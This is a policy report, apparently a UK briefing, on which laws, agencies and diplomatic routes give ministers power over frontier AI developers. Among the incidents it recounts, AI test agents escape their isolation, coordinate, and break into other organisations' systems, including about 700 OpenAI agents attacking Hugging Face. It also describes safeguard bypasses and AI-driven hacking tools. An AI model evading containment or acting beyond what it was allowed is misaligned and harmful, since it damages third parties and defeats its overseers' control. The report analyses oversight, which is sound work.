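The letter is about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little or no human involvement. AI companies increasingly use their current models to develop the next ones, and the directors wrote that the prospect of this happening without people "has come a lot closer in recent months". They also wrote that existing safety techniques had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable evidence that they would be adequate for much more capable systems. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham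 warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes these passages.

The directors' main conclusion is that they "believe, though remain highly uncertain", that on the present course AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, potentially causing significant harm. Public accounts left out some of this doubt. The Associated Press wrote that AISI "believes, though is not certain", which is considerably more confident. Burnham told the committee that "we're at the tipping point", while his office wrote in its release that the world was approaching one.

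A highly uncertain warning can still justify action because the possible harm is so large. This warning rests on two claims, one that safeguards fail and the other about how fast companies are automating their research. AISI has years of direct evidence for the first because its own staff keep breaking safeguards. For the second, it depends more on what the companies disclose.

The letter was not Burnham's only source, as he had spoken to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind the day before the directors signed it, but he built his appearance around it. He also offered AISI's expertise to other countries and asked it to prepare material on international standards. On the same day, Amodei said that Anthropic would delay the next stage of its latest model by six weeks to strengthen safety. The Associated Press account does not credit AISI with that decision.

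### Expertise against consent

The case for the voluntary model rests on the access AISI has gained under it. A regulator with legal powers but few specialists would have learned less from Mythos Preview than AISI did. Companies have reasons to take part. AISI's testing places little burden on them and draws on government knowledge of weapons and cyber threats that they cannot get elsewhere, and a flaw found in private is less embarrassing than a public disaster. They might also be more open with a research partner than with an inspector who can fine them, though this is hard to prove either way.

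De Zoete also argued, in writing to Parliament, that AISI's relationships let it test models that represent "industry-wide capability jumps". If several companies reach similar abilities at about the same time, a tester who misses one model can learn roughly what it can do from its rivals. This is reasonable for capability, but it does not work for safeguards or unsanctioned behaviour, which depend on how each company trained and protected its model. For example, a test of GPT-6 Astra gives little idea of how easily someone could get round the safeguards on Mythos 5.1.

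The September dispute showed that AISI's access depends on the company and, for American models, on the US government. Washington said it was reviewing models first for security reasons, so it is most likely to hold back the models with the greatest capacity for harm, which are the ones Britain most needs to understand. Putting AISI on a statutory footing could oblige a company to cooperate, but it could not make Washington grant an export licence.

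Trust between AISI and the AI companies can also make them too close. AISI itself has no commercial conflict of interest, as the Mint column argues, but the government as a whole wants these companies' investment. DSIT announced AISI's new name and an agreement with Anthropic on economic growth in the same press release. In September 2026 Onwurah asked Narayan how the government had assessed the conflict of interest before it let Matt Clifford take a senior role at Anthropic while he remained chair of ARIA, a public body that funds research. Her question was about ARIA's chair, but AISI recruits from the same small circle of people, and its credibility depends on outsiders believing that its staff would report bad news about a former employer.

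Parliament is poorly placed to check on AISI. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, asked in July to meet AISI for an inquiry into AI and work. He got no confirmation for almost two months, and was then given a date when MPs would be away for the party conferences. Byrne (2026) complained in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, "This is not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament." The delay may have been only bad scheduling in a busy summer, but no statute sets out what AISI must report, or to whom, so the committee had to rely on persistence.

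Byrne had no more success with the developer Anthropic. In October, METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported on how far AI was speeding up research at the company, a subject that also troubled AISI's directors. Anthropic broadly agreed with the findings but would not give Byrne's committee the full text because it said the redacted parts could help competitors. On 4 December, in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, Byrne (2026) asked again, this time for a confidential copy, and gave the company a week to reply.

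## Which existing laws let ministers act on AI companies?

No Act now in force gives ministers a simple power to stop a foreign company from releasing an AI model in Britain. Ministers have strong powers over takeovers, exports and national emergencies, and the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would give them some control over the technology that essential services buy. To see where these powers stop, suppose that a company in California plans to release a model next week. AISI's testers think the model would let an amateur break into hospital computers, but the company refuses to wait.

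| Law | Who uses it | Highest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| National Security and Investment Act 2021 | The minister responsible for investment screening, now in BIST | Five years in prison, and a fine of £10 million or 5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Export Control Act 2002 | BIST issues licences; HM Revenue and Customs investigates breaches | Ten years in prison |
| Cyber Security and Resilience Bill (not yet law) | Sector regulators, and ministers where national security is at risk | £17 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for defying a minister's direction |
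| Computer Misuse Act 1990 | Police and prosecutors | Life in prison, for attacks that endanger life or national security |
| Civil Contingencies Act 2004 | The King on ministers' advice, or a senior minister if there is no time | Three months in prison for breaking emergency regulations |

### Takeovers and other deals

Under the National Security and Investment Act, a minister can examine a deal that may put national security at risk, then clear it, attach conditions or block it. If the deal has already been completed, the minister can order the buyer to sell.

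Anyone who wants to acquire more than 25 per cent of the shares or votes in a company working in certain sensitive areas must notify the government and wait for approval. A deal completed without approval has no legal effect. The regime began in January 2022 with 17 of these areas, including AI, computing hardware and quantum technologies. The AI category covers only companies that develop AI for identifying or tracking people, objects or events, for advanced robotics, or for cyber security. A frontier developer would probably be covered because its models can do several of these things, but a small firm with a tool for writing advertisements might not be.

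The minister can also "call in" a deal that nobody had to notify, if they reasonably suspect it threatens national security. The power covers smaller stakes that bring real influence over a company, and purchases of assets such as designs, algorithms and software. After accepting a notification, the government has 30 working days to decide whether to call the deal in. A full assessment can take another 30 working days, which the minister can extend by 45, or by more if the buyer agrees. If nobody notified the deal, the minister has six months from learning of it to call it in, and usually no more than five years from its completion.

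Ministers have used the Act on chips and on technology close to AI. In July 2022, the business secretary blocked a deal outright for the first time, stopping the University of Manchester from licensing a vision sensor to a Chinese company, Beijing Infinite Vision Technology. The sensor processes images on the chip that captures them, which is useful in both toy robots and military drones. The case shows that the Act can reach a transaction as small as a licence, even when no company or patent is sold. That November, ministers ordered Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in the Netherlands, to sell at least 86 per cent of Britain's largest chip factory, in Newport. Nexperia had completed the purchase more than a year earlier.

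The list of sensitive areas changes from time to time, and in 2025 the government proposed separate entries for semiconductors and critical minerals. The main change in 2026 was that the screening officials moved to BIST.

The Act also applies to foreign-owned companies. If the Californian company bought a British AI firm, or if someone bought the Californian company, ministers could examine the deal because the company has customers in Britain. But they could not use the Act to stop the company launching a product, because a launch is not a change of ownership. They also could not require the buyer in an unrelated takeover to shelve its dangerous model as a condition of approval, because conditions have to address a risk that the deal creates.

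A lawyer might argue that a licence to run the model gives each business customer the use of an asset, so the minister can call in the deal. That argument might work for a single licence to one worrying customer, as the Manchester case suggests. But it seems a poor fit for a public release to millions of people, most of whom will only send the model questions over the internet.

### Exports

Britain has the same kind of export control law that the US government used against Anthropic's models in June 2026, but most frontier AI companies are based elsewhere. An exporter needs a licence to send listed goods, software or technology abroad. The lists cover weapons and "dual-use" items, which have both civil and military uses, and in 2024 ministers added some quantum computers and advanced chip technology. Emailing a controlled design abroad counts as an export. Ministers can also require a licence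 for an unlisted item by telling the exporter that the item may contribute to weapons of mass destruction.

These rules fit AI models awkwardly. A model's weights are the numbers set in training that it needs to run, and a company can send them abroad as a file. But the lists describe items by technical function, and officials wrote them without general-purpose models in mind. Weights specially developed for a controlled weapon could match an entry, but an ordinary chatbot's probably would not. Much of the regime also exempts software and technology already in the public domain, so it is weakest for open models.

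Cloud access is harder still to control. A customer abroad who sends questions to a model in a London data centre never receives the weights. An answer might contain controlled technology, such as a detailed design for a missile part, but access to the model is not obviously an export.

Export controls do not apply when a Californian company supplies its model to Britain, because the model is coming into the country. Britain's general power to restrict imports dates from 1939 and covers goods, and a service delivered over the internet is not a good in the ordinary sense. If the developer were in London, as Google DeepMind is, ministers might be able to use export controls to stop it from sending particular weights to a particular country, but they could not use them to keep the model from British customers.

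### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

The Bill is the only legislation here that ministers have been changing with AI in mind. They introduced it on 12 November 2025. It first passed the Commons on 16 June 2026 and went through committee in the Lords in September, according to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reported that MPs considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November. The Bill was still not law on 30 November, when the Prime Minister's Office said the government would pass it and table a further amendment. That amendment doesn't concern AI developers, but promises a review of whether the Bill should cover government services, an omission that became awkward after an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions.

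The Bill updates 2018 regulations that require operators of essential services, such as power, water, transport and health, to protect their computer systems. According to Hunton's *Draft UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill Enters UK Parliament* (2025), the additions include medium and large data centres, medium and large companies that manage other organisations' IT, and any supplier that a regulator designates as critical. The last group matters because an attack on a supplier can do as much damage as an attack on its customer. After criminals attacked Synnovis, which runs blood tests for the NHS, about 11,000 appointments were cancelled, according to Mondaq's *The UK Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*.

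All of these organisations would have to meet security standards and plan for failures. They would have to notify their regulator and the government's National Cyber Security Centre within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, and submit a fuller report within 72 hours. Data centres and IT providers might also have to warn affected customers. The bill as introduced set the maximum fine for a serious breach at £17 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever was higher, with a lower band of £10 million or 2 per cent for lesser breaches. *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reported that later government changes would widen the range of incidents that organisations must report.

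The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would let ministers themselves give directions in response to a cyber threat to national security. They could, for instance, order a company to monitor its systems more closely or to separate a high-risk network from the rest. It was uncertain how far Parliament could check such orders. In February the Conservative MP Ben Spencer asked whether some part of Parliament would be able to scrutinise directions that ministers had redacted, and the minister answered "Yes". Two weeks later, after committee members had received a letter, Spencer raised a point of order about that answer (Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Seventh sitting) Debate* (2026)).

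In August ministers proposed going further, with amendments that would let them order an essential service to take extra precautions with a supplier, phase out the supplier's products or, in the most serious cases, stop buying from it, according to ITPro's *UK gov floats new essential services measures*. The government presented this as protection against vendors with links to hostile states. Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* quotes Lord Holmes, who has long campaigned for AI regulation, warning that ministers could also force companies to submit technology contracts for security clearance before signing them.

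If these amendments become law, a minister might be able to keep the Californian model out of British hospitals and power stations, but would have to show that its maker posed a serious enough risk. This would address the risk from a model that is itself unreliable or compromised, but not the danger in the example, because a criminal can use the model to attack a hospital that has never bought it.

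#### The AI clause

The government changed its position on AI during the Bill's passage. In February the minister rejected a proposal for AI-specific incident reporting, arguing that the Bill was "technology-agnostic" and that singling out AI would give one source of risk undue priority (committee debate, *Clause 15*, TheyWorkForYou). Over the summer, AI agents being tested at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems. On 12 October, Narayan told MPs that Britain could not "rely solely on the companies" to assess and manage the risks (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). In his speech that day, he promised that the Bill would cover both loss of control and near misses, Infosecurity Magazine reported.

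The government tabled its AI clause a week later, on 19 October. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the clause's purpose was to find out how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats, and consultation and secondary legislation (detailed rules that ministers make under an Act) would follow.

Sources disagree about whether the clause binds developers. Smith (2026) argued in an opinion article, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, that the clause would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models and penalise those that refused. She added that if an energy company or data centre used a model, its developer could come within the Bill as a critical supplier. Miller gave a much narrower reading in *Cyber security*, writing that the clause lets the government gather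 information when "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent has caused an incident, while near misses would be reported voluntarily, if at all. When Dame Chi Onwurah asked the minister in November for an example of what the clause would cover, he said he might have to write to her.

Neither writer is neutral. Smith worries that regulation will delay British access to the best models, and cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI that found companies delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in Britain compared with the United States. Miller's company monitors AI agents, so he has an interest in stricter rules. But their accounts differ less than they seem to, because Smith was writing about the most that ministers could do with the clause, and Miller about what it would do in a typical case. The clause imposes little on anyone until ministers make the secondary legislation,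 which will contain the detail.

For now, the Bill's firm duties fall on operators of essential services and the companies that supply them with digital infrastructure. A frontier developer would come under those duties if it ran a large enough data centre in Britain or if a regulator designated it as a critical supplier. The AI clause may well add duties to supply information or test models. Even on Smith's reading, ministers could examine a model and punish a company that did not cooperate, but not decide whether the company may release it. A penalty for refusing a test would still be a considerable change for AISI, which currently depends on companies' consent.

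### When an agent does the hacking

The Computer Misuse Act is Britain's main law against hacking, and the one most people would try to use if an AI agent broke into a British company. It gives ministers no powers to issue orders, since the police investigate and prosecutors decide whether to bring a case.

The basic offence is unauthorised access. A person commits it by making a computer do something, intending to access a program or data and knowing that they have no permission. This is easy to apply if a criminal tells an AI agent to break into a bank's systems, because the agent is a tool and the person using it has the intention and knowledge.

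The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, is a much harder case. Mondaq reports that about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate, and that some 700 of them took part in a real attack. If the victim had been a British company, the harm would have been the same as in a deliberate attack, but nobody would have had the guilty state of mind. An AI agent is not a person in law, so it cannot be guilty of anything, and OpenAI's engineers had set up a test and apparently did not intend or know about the break-in.

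A prosecutor might do better with the more serious offence of impairing a computer, because recklessness about the damage is enough and causing an act counts as doing it. The accused must still have known that the act was unauthorised. A company that keeps running an agent after several break-ins will find it hard to claim that it did not expect another, but it may have known only that the agent might break in somewhere, not that it was doing so. Courts have not yet settled how much that difference matters for AI.

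It is also an offence to supply an article, including a computer program, in the belief that it is likely to be used for hacking. This is the closest existing law to a rule on release. If the Californian company had read AISI's findings and released the model anyway, its managers might be asked what they believed. They would answer that nearly all their customers are honest and that the model, like most security tools, also helps people repair weak systems. The maximum sentence is two years, and a prosecution would come after the release. British courts can try a hacking case if the target computer is in Britain, wherever the hacker was, but the accused still has to be brought to Britain.

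### Emergency powers

Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act gives ministers the broadest power on the list. They can make emergency regulations that do almost anything an Act of Parliament could do, including banning activities and taking property. They could order internet providers to block a model, or order data centres in Britain to stop running it.

Ministers can make emergency regulations only when an emergency has happened, is happening or is about to happen. An emergency means a threat of serious damage to human welfare or the environment in some part of the country, or to national security from war or terrorism. Disruption of health services, energy, money or communications can count as damage to human welfare. The regulations must be urgently necessary and proportionate, and existing law must be inadequate or too slow. The regulations lapse after seven days unless both Houses approve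 them, and after 30 days in any case, although ministers can make new ones. They cannot amend the Human Rights Act, and the courts can strike them down.

These powers suit an attack already under way. If AI agents were disabling hospital systems across England, ministers could plausibly use them within hours. In the Californian case, the government would have to persuade a court that a product launch meant an emergency was "about to occur", even though the damage depended on unknown criminals acting at an unknown date. A test showing that the model could disable hospital systems unaided might be enough. General concern about the pace of AI would not be, even if ministers describe the present as a tipping point. Governments have also tended not to use these powers. In the Covid-19 pandemic, ministers asked Parliament for a new Act instead.

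A related power in the Communications Act 2003 lets a minister require Ofcom to have a telecoms network or service suspended or restricted on grounds of public safety or national security. But this applies to companies that carry the traffic, not to those that provide chatbots. Suspending a network to block one model would also cut off the network's other users.

### What is left for the minister to try

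A few other laws let ministers act on technology companies more directly, for particular purposes. The Treasury can designate a supplier as a "critical third party" if its failure could threaten the financial system. The Bank of England and the financial regulators then supervise the services it provides to banks. The Treasury designated five suppliers in November 2026, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up*. A frontier developer could be designated if enough banks came to depend on its models, but the supervision would cover only its services to banks.

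The ministerial power over chatbots in the Crime and Policing Act 2026 deals more directly with AI. De Wolfe reported in *Lords vote will make it illegal to supply AI chatbots* that in March peers backed a government proposal to let the technology secretary amend the Online Safety Act to reduce the risks from illegal AI-generated content. The secretary would have to consult first and get the approval of both Houses. The Online Safety Act applies to foreign services with British users, and Ofcom can ask a court to block a service as a last resort, so the power gives ministers real influence over foreign companies. But it deals with illegal content, and code that finds a weakness in a hospital's network is often legal because the hospital's own staff need the same code to fix it.

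Sanctions might offer a better legal route. The Sanctions and Anti-Money Laundering Act 2018 lets ministers make regulations in the interests of national security, and in 2022 they used it to make internet providers, social media companies and app stores block Russian state media. In principle, they could write similar regulations for a company that insisted on supplying a dangerous model, subject to Parliament's approval. But a British government seems very unlikely to treat a large American company the way it treated Russian state media, especially while it needs the US government's consent to test American models.

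So a minister could lawfully stop the release only in extreme circumstances, and would be acting mostly against the British companies that carry or host the model. In ordinary circumstances, the minister could ask the company to wait, warn the public and prepare the hospitals. Ministers seem to know that their powers are limited, since Howse reported in September 2026 that they were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks. In May, Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* reported that ministers had not endorsed a plan from backbench MPs for an emergency power to shut down data centres and AI systems.

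Geography would also limit what a new power could achieve. Once the company publishes the weights, anyone can download and copy them, and no British order will get them back. If it keeps them on its own servers and blocks British customers, a criminal in another country can still use the model to attack a British hospital.

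## What can the Ministry of Defence and the security agencies do?

The MoD can decide which AI systems the armed forces use and what developers must prove first. The security agencies can gather intelligence, warn people about threats and help the victims of attacks. Neither can order a developer to change a model or delay a release, so their influence over frontier AI depends on money, technical knowledge and the classified information they can share.

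The MoD buys AI, sets rules for its own use of AI, and pays for research, much of it through its Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl). It also tries to attract civilian investment into research with military uses, partly by simplifying access to defence data, according to its AI centre's official page, *Defence Artificial Intelligence Centre*.

### What a military AI system has to prove

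The main rulebook is the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), which officials call JSP 936. It applies to software that picks out objects in surveillance images, to autonomous vehicles and to language models that handle personnel matters. It does not cover low-risk office tools such as Microsoft's Copilot.

Every use of AI needs an ethical risk rating, based on the likelihood and severity of harm, which determines who must approve the system. The second permanent secretary, one of the department's top civil servants, deals with critical and severe risks, and can pass exceptional cases to ministers. Major risks go to a department-wide body, such as the committee that approves large investments. The Army, the Navy and other parts of defence approve systems with moderate or minor risks themselves.

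The rating covers only the risk that remains if the safeguards work as intended. This avoids delaying a system whose dangers are well controlled, but a team that overestimates its safeguards will send a dangerous system to a lower level of approval than it needs. This mistake is easy to make with frontier models, because AISI keeps finding ways round their safeguards.

The team must define the conditions in which the system will operate and set performance targets. It then tests the system across those conditions, including unusual cases, and shows that it stays safe outside them. A separate group checks the results with data the developers did not use in training. Suppliers must show that they have suitable staff and experience, and someone must document where all the training data came from. If a system in service behaves unacceptably, its users must withdraw it until the right people have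 reviewed it.

Frontier developers would find the rule on training data very hard to meet, because they train on much of the public internet and usually keep the details secret. The MoD described JSP 936 as in many ways an "ideal end state", and it lets teams adapt requirements they cannot meet if they assess and manage the extra risk. The MoD will therefore probably have to adapt its requirements most for the most capable models.

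By October 2025, 17 defence organisations had each nominated a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who sets up procedures and submits an annual assurance statement but does not test systems. In *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), a report on these officers' work, the Ministry of Defence judged that its implementation of responsible AI was "at a formative stage".

### Who answers for a weapon

The MoD has "no intention of developing a fully autonomous weapon", and it wants "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, according to Computer Weekly's *UK MoD awards more than two dozen contracts for AI targeting systems* (2026). The second phrase does not clearly require a person to approve every shot. Some of the involvement can come earlier, when engineers test the weapon or a commander limits where and for how long it may operate.

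Under JSP 936, people remain responsible for what an AI system does, and the responsibility does not fall only on the operator. For each use of a system, the MoD has to set out how people control it and who is accountable for the result. With a drone swarm that hunts tanks, for example, one officer might answer for the training data, another for accepting the test results, and the commander for launching the swarm in that place. If the commander later wanted to use the swarm in a town, the MoD would have to work out the controls and responsibilities again.

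Critics told Computer Weekly that faster targeting with AI would inevitably lead to more civilian casualties. Naming a responsible person does not fully address this concern, because an officer who has a few seconds to check each target is accountable but has little chance to disagree with the software's proposal. That chance depends largely on how many targets the software proposes and how long the officer has to check them, which JSP 936 leaves to each project.

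### From the Strategic Defence Review to Taskforce RAID

The 2025 Strategic Defence Review promised to make the armed forces ten times more lethal within ten years by combining firepower, surveillance, autonomy and data. The government also committed at least 10 per cent of the equipment budget to new technologies. The Army's Asgard programme, which uses AI to find and strike targets faster, has more than £1 billion in funding. In January 2026, the MoD named 26 companies that will work on its decision-making software over four years, including the military AI specialists Anduril and Helsing, as well as BT and Deloitte.

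Keir Starmer launched Taskforce RAID (Rapid AI Delivery) in June 2026 to get AI tools to the armed forces more quickly. It is part of the MoD and reports to the Chief of the Defence Staff, the head of the armed forces. It is separate from the AI Taskforce in the OPMC, but the two work together. RAID has £100 million from the Defence Investment Plan, the MoD's later spending plan. Its official page, *Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce (TF RAID)*, lists four areas of work: analysing intelligence, making sense of radio and radar signals, planning operations, and using autonomous systems. The launch announcement, *New taskforce to put AI on the UK's frontline*, sets out exemptions from standard financial and procedural controls, but RAID still has to follow the MoD's AI policies.

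RAID's public record consists mostly of competitions and contracts. In September it invited British companies to compete for access to Ukrainian battlefield data, which up to 12 of them will use to develop AI for drone swarms. The database includes more than 6 million detections of objects such as tanks and artillery, according to the Ministry of Defence's *British companies to access prized Ukraine data to develop AI drone swarms*. In December a British company, Arondite, won a £3.1 million contract from the Sovereign AI programme to support RAID's work. The contract will let the forces change AI models without replacing the underlying systems. The Royal Navy and 16 Air Assault Brigade already used Arondite's main platform, according to the Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs*, so their use of it is weak evidence of what RAID has achieved.

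Soon after the launch, defence founders and investors told Coulter, a reporter at Sifted, that the MoD's slow procurement could undermine RAID. The exemptions are meant to deal with this, but six months is too short to tell whether they have.

RAID's budget is small by military standards. The Defence Investment Plan gave the same amount to UK Commando Force alone, according to the Ministry of Defence's *UK Commandos to get AI-enabled edge from British scale-up Arondite*. The government plans to spend £298 billion on the armed forces over four years, and in 2025/26 the MoD spent a record £34.1 billion with British industry. Neither total shows how much is for AI, which the MoD often buys as part of another product, such as a drone.

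### GCHQ and the National Cyber Security Centre

GCHQ is the intelligence agency that intercepts communications and other signals. It can also hack into computers if a minister signs a warrant and a senior judge approves it. These powers might help ministers learn what a hostile state is doing with AI, but they do not let GCHQ tell a company how to build a model.

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which opened in 2016, is the part of GCHQ that deals with the public and businesses. It advises organisations, assesses threats and helps during serious attacks. In the year to August 2026 it received 1,831 reports of cyber attacks, of which 337 needed its support and 80 were nationally significant, according to IT Pro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*. After the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions in November, the NCSC helped the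 department investigate and restore its services. The NCSC also uses frontier AI for defence. During a pilot, its Project DROMOS found hundreds of possible weaknesses in government code, according to *NCSC Annual Review*, a summary by techUK, the technology industry's trade body.

The NCSC published its best-known guidance for AI developers in November 2023, jointly with its American counterpart and with the support of agencies in 18 countries. The guidance covers AI systems from design to daily operation and includes advice on protecting a model's weights from theft. It is voluntary, but developers' security staff have good reason to take it seriously because the NCSC sees attacks that a single company would not.

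GCHQ answers to the Foreign Secretary, while MI5, the domestic security service, answers to the Home Secretary. This division complicates AI policy. If foreign spies tried to steal a model from a laboratory in London, MI5 would pursue the spies and the NCSC would help the laboratory secure its computers, each under a different secretary of state. Narayan has no authority over either agency, so the Prime Minister or a cabinet committee has to settle any AI policy that involves him and both agencies. One advantage of the division is that a minister trying to attract AI companies to Britain cannot order the agencies to soften a warning about them.

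### The Laboratory for AI Security Research

The Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR) brings several of these organisations together. Pat McFadden, then the senior minister in the Cabinet Office, announced it in November 2024 with £8.22 million of initial government funding. Its government partners include GCHQ, the NCSC, Dstl, AISI and the Foreign Office. Its other partners include the Alan Turing Institute, the University of Oxford, Queen's University Belfast and Plexal, a company that runs innovation programmes.

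LASR's researchers study how attackers could corrupt or deceive an AI system, and how AI will change cyber attack and defence. This overlaps with AISI's work, but AISI concentrates on testing particular models. LASR also lets the agencies work with academics who would not join an intelligence service. It has no authority over AI companies, and its initial funding was far less than those companies spend on research.

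### The warnings of late 2026

On 3 November 2026, the NCSC forecast that AI-powered malware would feature in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure by 2028. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026) reports the NCSC's forecast as "highly likely", but techUK's summary uses "likely". In British intelligence assessments, "highly likely" means a roughly 80 to 90 per cent chance and "likely" means about 55 to 75 per cent.

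Three weeks later, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. Attackers were using "agentic offensive frameworks", which let an AI model run ordinary hacking tools, study the results and try again. The NCSC found that the attackers exploited no new weaknesses and that the tools did nothing a typical attacker couldn't do (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). But the attacks had become faster, cheaper and more persistent. They were also easy to detect, though the NCSC warned that this might change.

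On 30 November, Burnham told MPs that the NCSC had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. The reports came from public and private organisations, but he gave no breakdown, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* (2026). Without the underlying counts, his comparison could mean a rise from one report a month to seven, or from 50 to more than 300. It also does not show how many attacks succeeded, or how anyone established that AI had played a part. A real rise in attacks seems likely, but some of the increase in reports may reflect better detection, since the NCSC's November advice included how to recognise these attacks (Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*).

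The next day the NCSC published another warning, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that two AI models had solved the hardest hacking exercise AISI had built, which had no planted flaw. The attacks in November relied on familiar mistakes, such as leaked passwords, which any organisation can fix. If models can now find flaws that nobody knew about, even a well-run organisation is at risk.

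### How far can defence shape frontier AI?

As a large buyer, the MoD can set demanding conditions for its suppliers. Under JSP 936, it already asks them for evidence that most customers would never request. *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026), a letter to staff from the MoD's leaders, also says they want to avoid depending on any one supplier and to explore with AISI ways to quickly evaluate "any model, from any supplier for any task".

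However, frontier developers do not need the MoD's money. The leading laboratories have revenues of tens of billions of dollars a year, so RAID's whole £100 million would add less than 1 per cent to any one laboratory's revenue. The letter also promises to work with the US government to help Britain get access to American models, which suggests that the MoD's bargaining position is weak. City AM's *UK defence chief* reports that Sir Richard Knighton, the Chief of the Defence Staff, spoke in June of the need to "keep pace with the frontier", which implies that he expects others to set the direction.

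Britain would have more influence if it bought AI jointly with its allies. When the MoD published JSP 936, NATO was developing a certification standard for responsible AI, and developers would find a requirement shared by all its members much harder to ignore. But the United States is by far the largest military buyer, and without it a NATO standard would lose most of its influence on developers. Britain's classified knowledge, which already helps AISI get access to models, is probably more valuable to a frontier developer than a British contract. The MoD has more power over smaller firms such as Arondite, which build military software around other companies' models, but the conditions it sets for them affect how the armed forces use a model, not how its developer trains it.

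Military demand may also work against the government's safety aims. The MoD's leaders told staff that defence must adopt AI "faster than our adversaries", and they want frontier models on networks at every level of secrecy as soon as possible. This urgency gives the government less reason to ask developers to slow down. AISI could end up helping the MoD to use the same models it has warned the Prime Minister about.

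The MoD argues that responsible development produces more reliable equipment, which gives the armed forces an advantage. This is a good argument about reliability and security, because soldiers suffer when their equipment fails. Methods that the MoD and AISI develop for testing military systems could also be useful elsewhere. But the MoD accepts in JSP 936 that ethical risks may require trade-offs with military needs. The argument is weakest on the pace of development, because a country that slows down bears the military disadvantage itself, while everyone, including its adversaries, benefits from the safer pace.

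## What can the Foreign Office and British diplomacy achieve?

The main reason to seek an international agreement on AI is that no country wants to slow down alone. Since 2023, British diplomats and ministers have helped create a shared scientific report, a network of testing institutes and written safety promises from companies. They have not secured an agreement that legally binds any frontier developer. Andy Burnham hopes to get further when Britain holds the G20 presidency in 2027, but the president of the United States, a G20 member, has said he sees no need for guardrails.

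### Who negotiates what

The FCDO runs the embassies, handles most treaties and speaks for Britain at the United Nations, but it does not lead on AI. The Prime Minister leads on the G20 because it is a forum for heads of government. Each leader appoints a personal representative, or sherpa, to negotiate the summit text. Narayan, the AI minister, deals with foreign technology ministers and AI companies. AISI's staff work with testing institutes in other countries and are preparing technical standards for the G20 to discuss.

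Narayan has no post in the FCDO, so if he wants an ambassador to press a foreign government on AI, he has to go through Ed Miliband, the Foreign Secretary. Relations with Europe work differently, because Hamish Falconer is a minister in both the FCDO and the Cabinet Office, as the Foreign Affairs Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) records. Narayan should at least find an informed audience at the FCDO, because its most senior official, Lindy Cameron, used to run the NCSC and was later High Commissioner to India.

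Other departments sometimes lead on AI diplomacy. In September 2024 the justice secretary signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI, the first binding international treaty on the subject. It is mainly about human rights, lets each country decide how to apply it to private companies, and exempts national security, so it gives Britain little influence over frontier developers.

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

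Four summits since 2023 account for most of Britain's record.

| Summit | Who signed | Main promise | Was it kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | To study the risks of frontier AI together and meet again | Yes, though it asked little |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 16 companies, later 20 | To publish a safety framework by February 2025 and hold back models too dangerous to make safe | Partly |
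| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries and organisations, including China and India, but not the US or Britain | To make AI open, inclusive, ethical and sustainable | Too general to test |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | More than 80 countries, including the US, China and Britain | To spread the benefits of AI through voluntary cooperation | Too general to test |

At Bletchley, Rishi Sunak got American and Chinese ministers to sign the same statement that frontier AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. Several governments, not including China, also agreed with leading developers that states should help test new models before release, and this narrower agreement had more practical effect. The companies were slow to act on it. In April 2024 Politico reported that most had still not given AISI access to models before release, but by the end of that year AISI had tested new models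 from Anthropic and OpenAI in advance.

The Seoul commitments are the most specific of the four. Each company promised to define the point at which a severe risk from its models would become intolerable, and to explain how it would stay below that point. If it could not, it would not develop or release the model. METR, the American evaluator, counted 12 companies with published frameworks soon after the deadline. But each company chose its own thresholds, and the stricter they were, the more likely it was to break its promise. Nobody was appointed to judge whether companies had complied. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaching the commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published detailed safety information. Google said it was meeting its commitments, and the dispute went no further.

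Keir Starmer's government said it refused to sign the Paris declaration because the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal well enough with national security. Both criticisms were fair. But the only other prominent refusal came from the Trump administration, which objected to heavy regulation, and critics suspected that Britain wanted to stay on good terms with Washington. The refusal had no legal consequences for Britain, but it left the country, which had started the summits, outside an agreement that China and most of Europe had joined.

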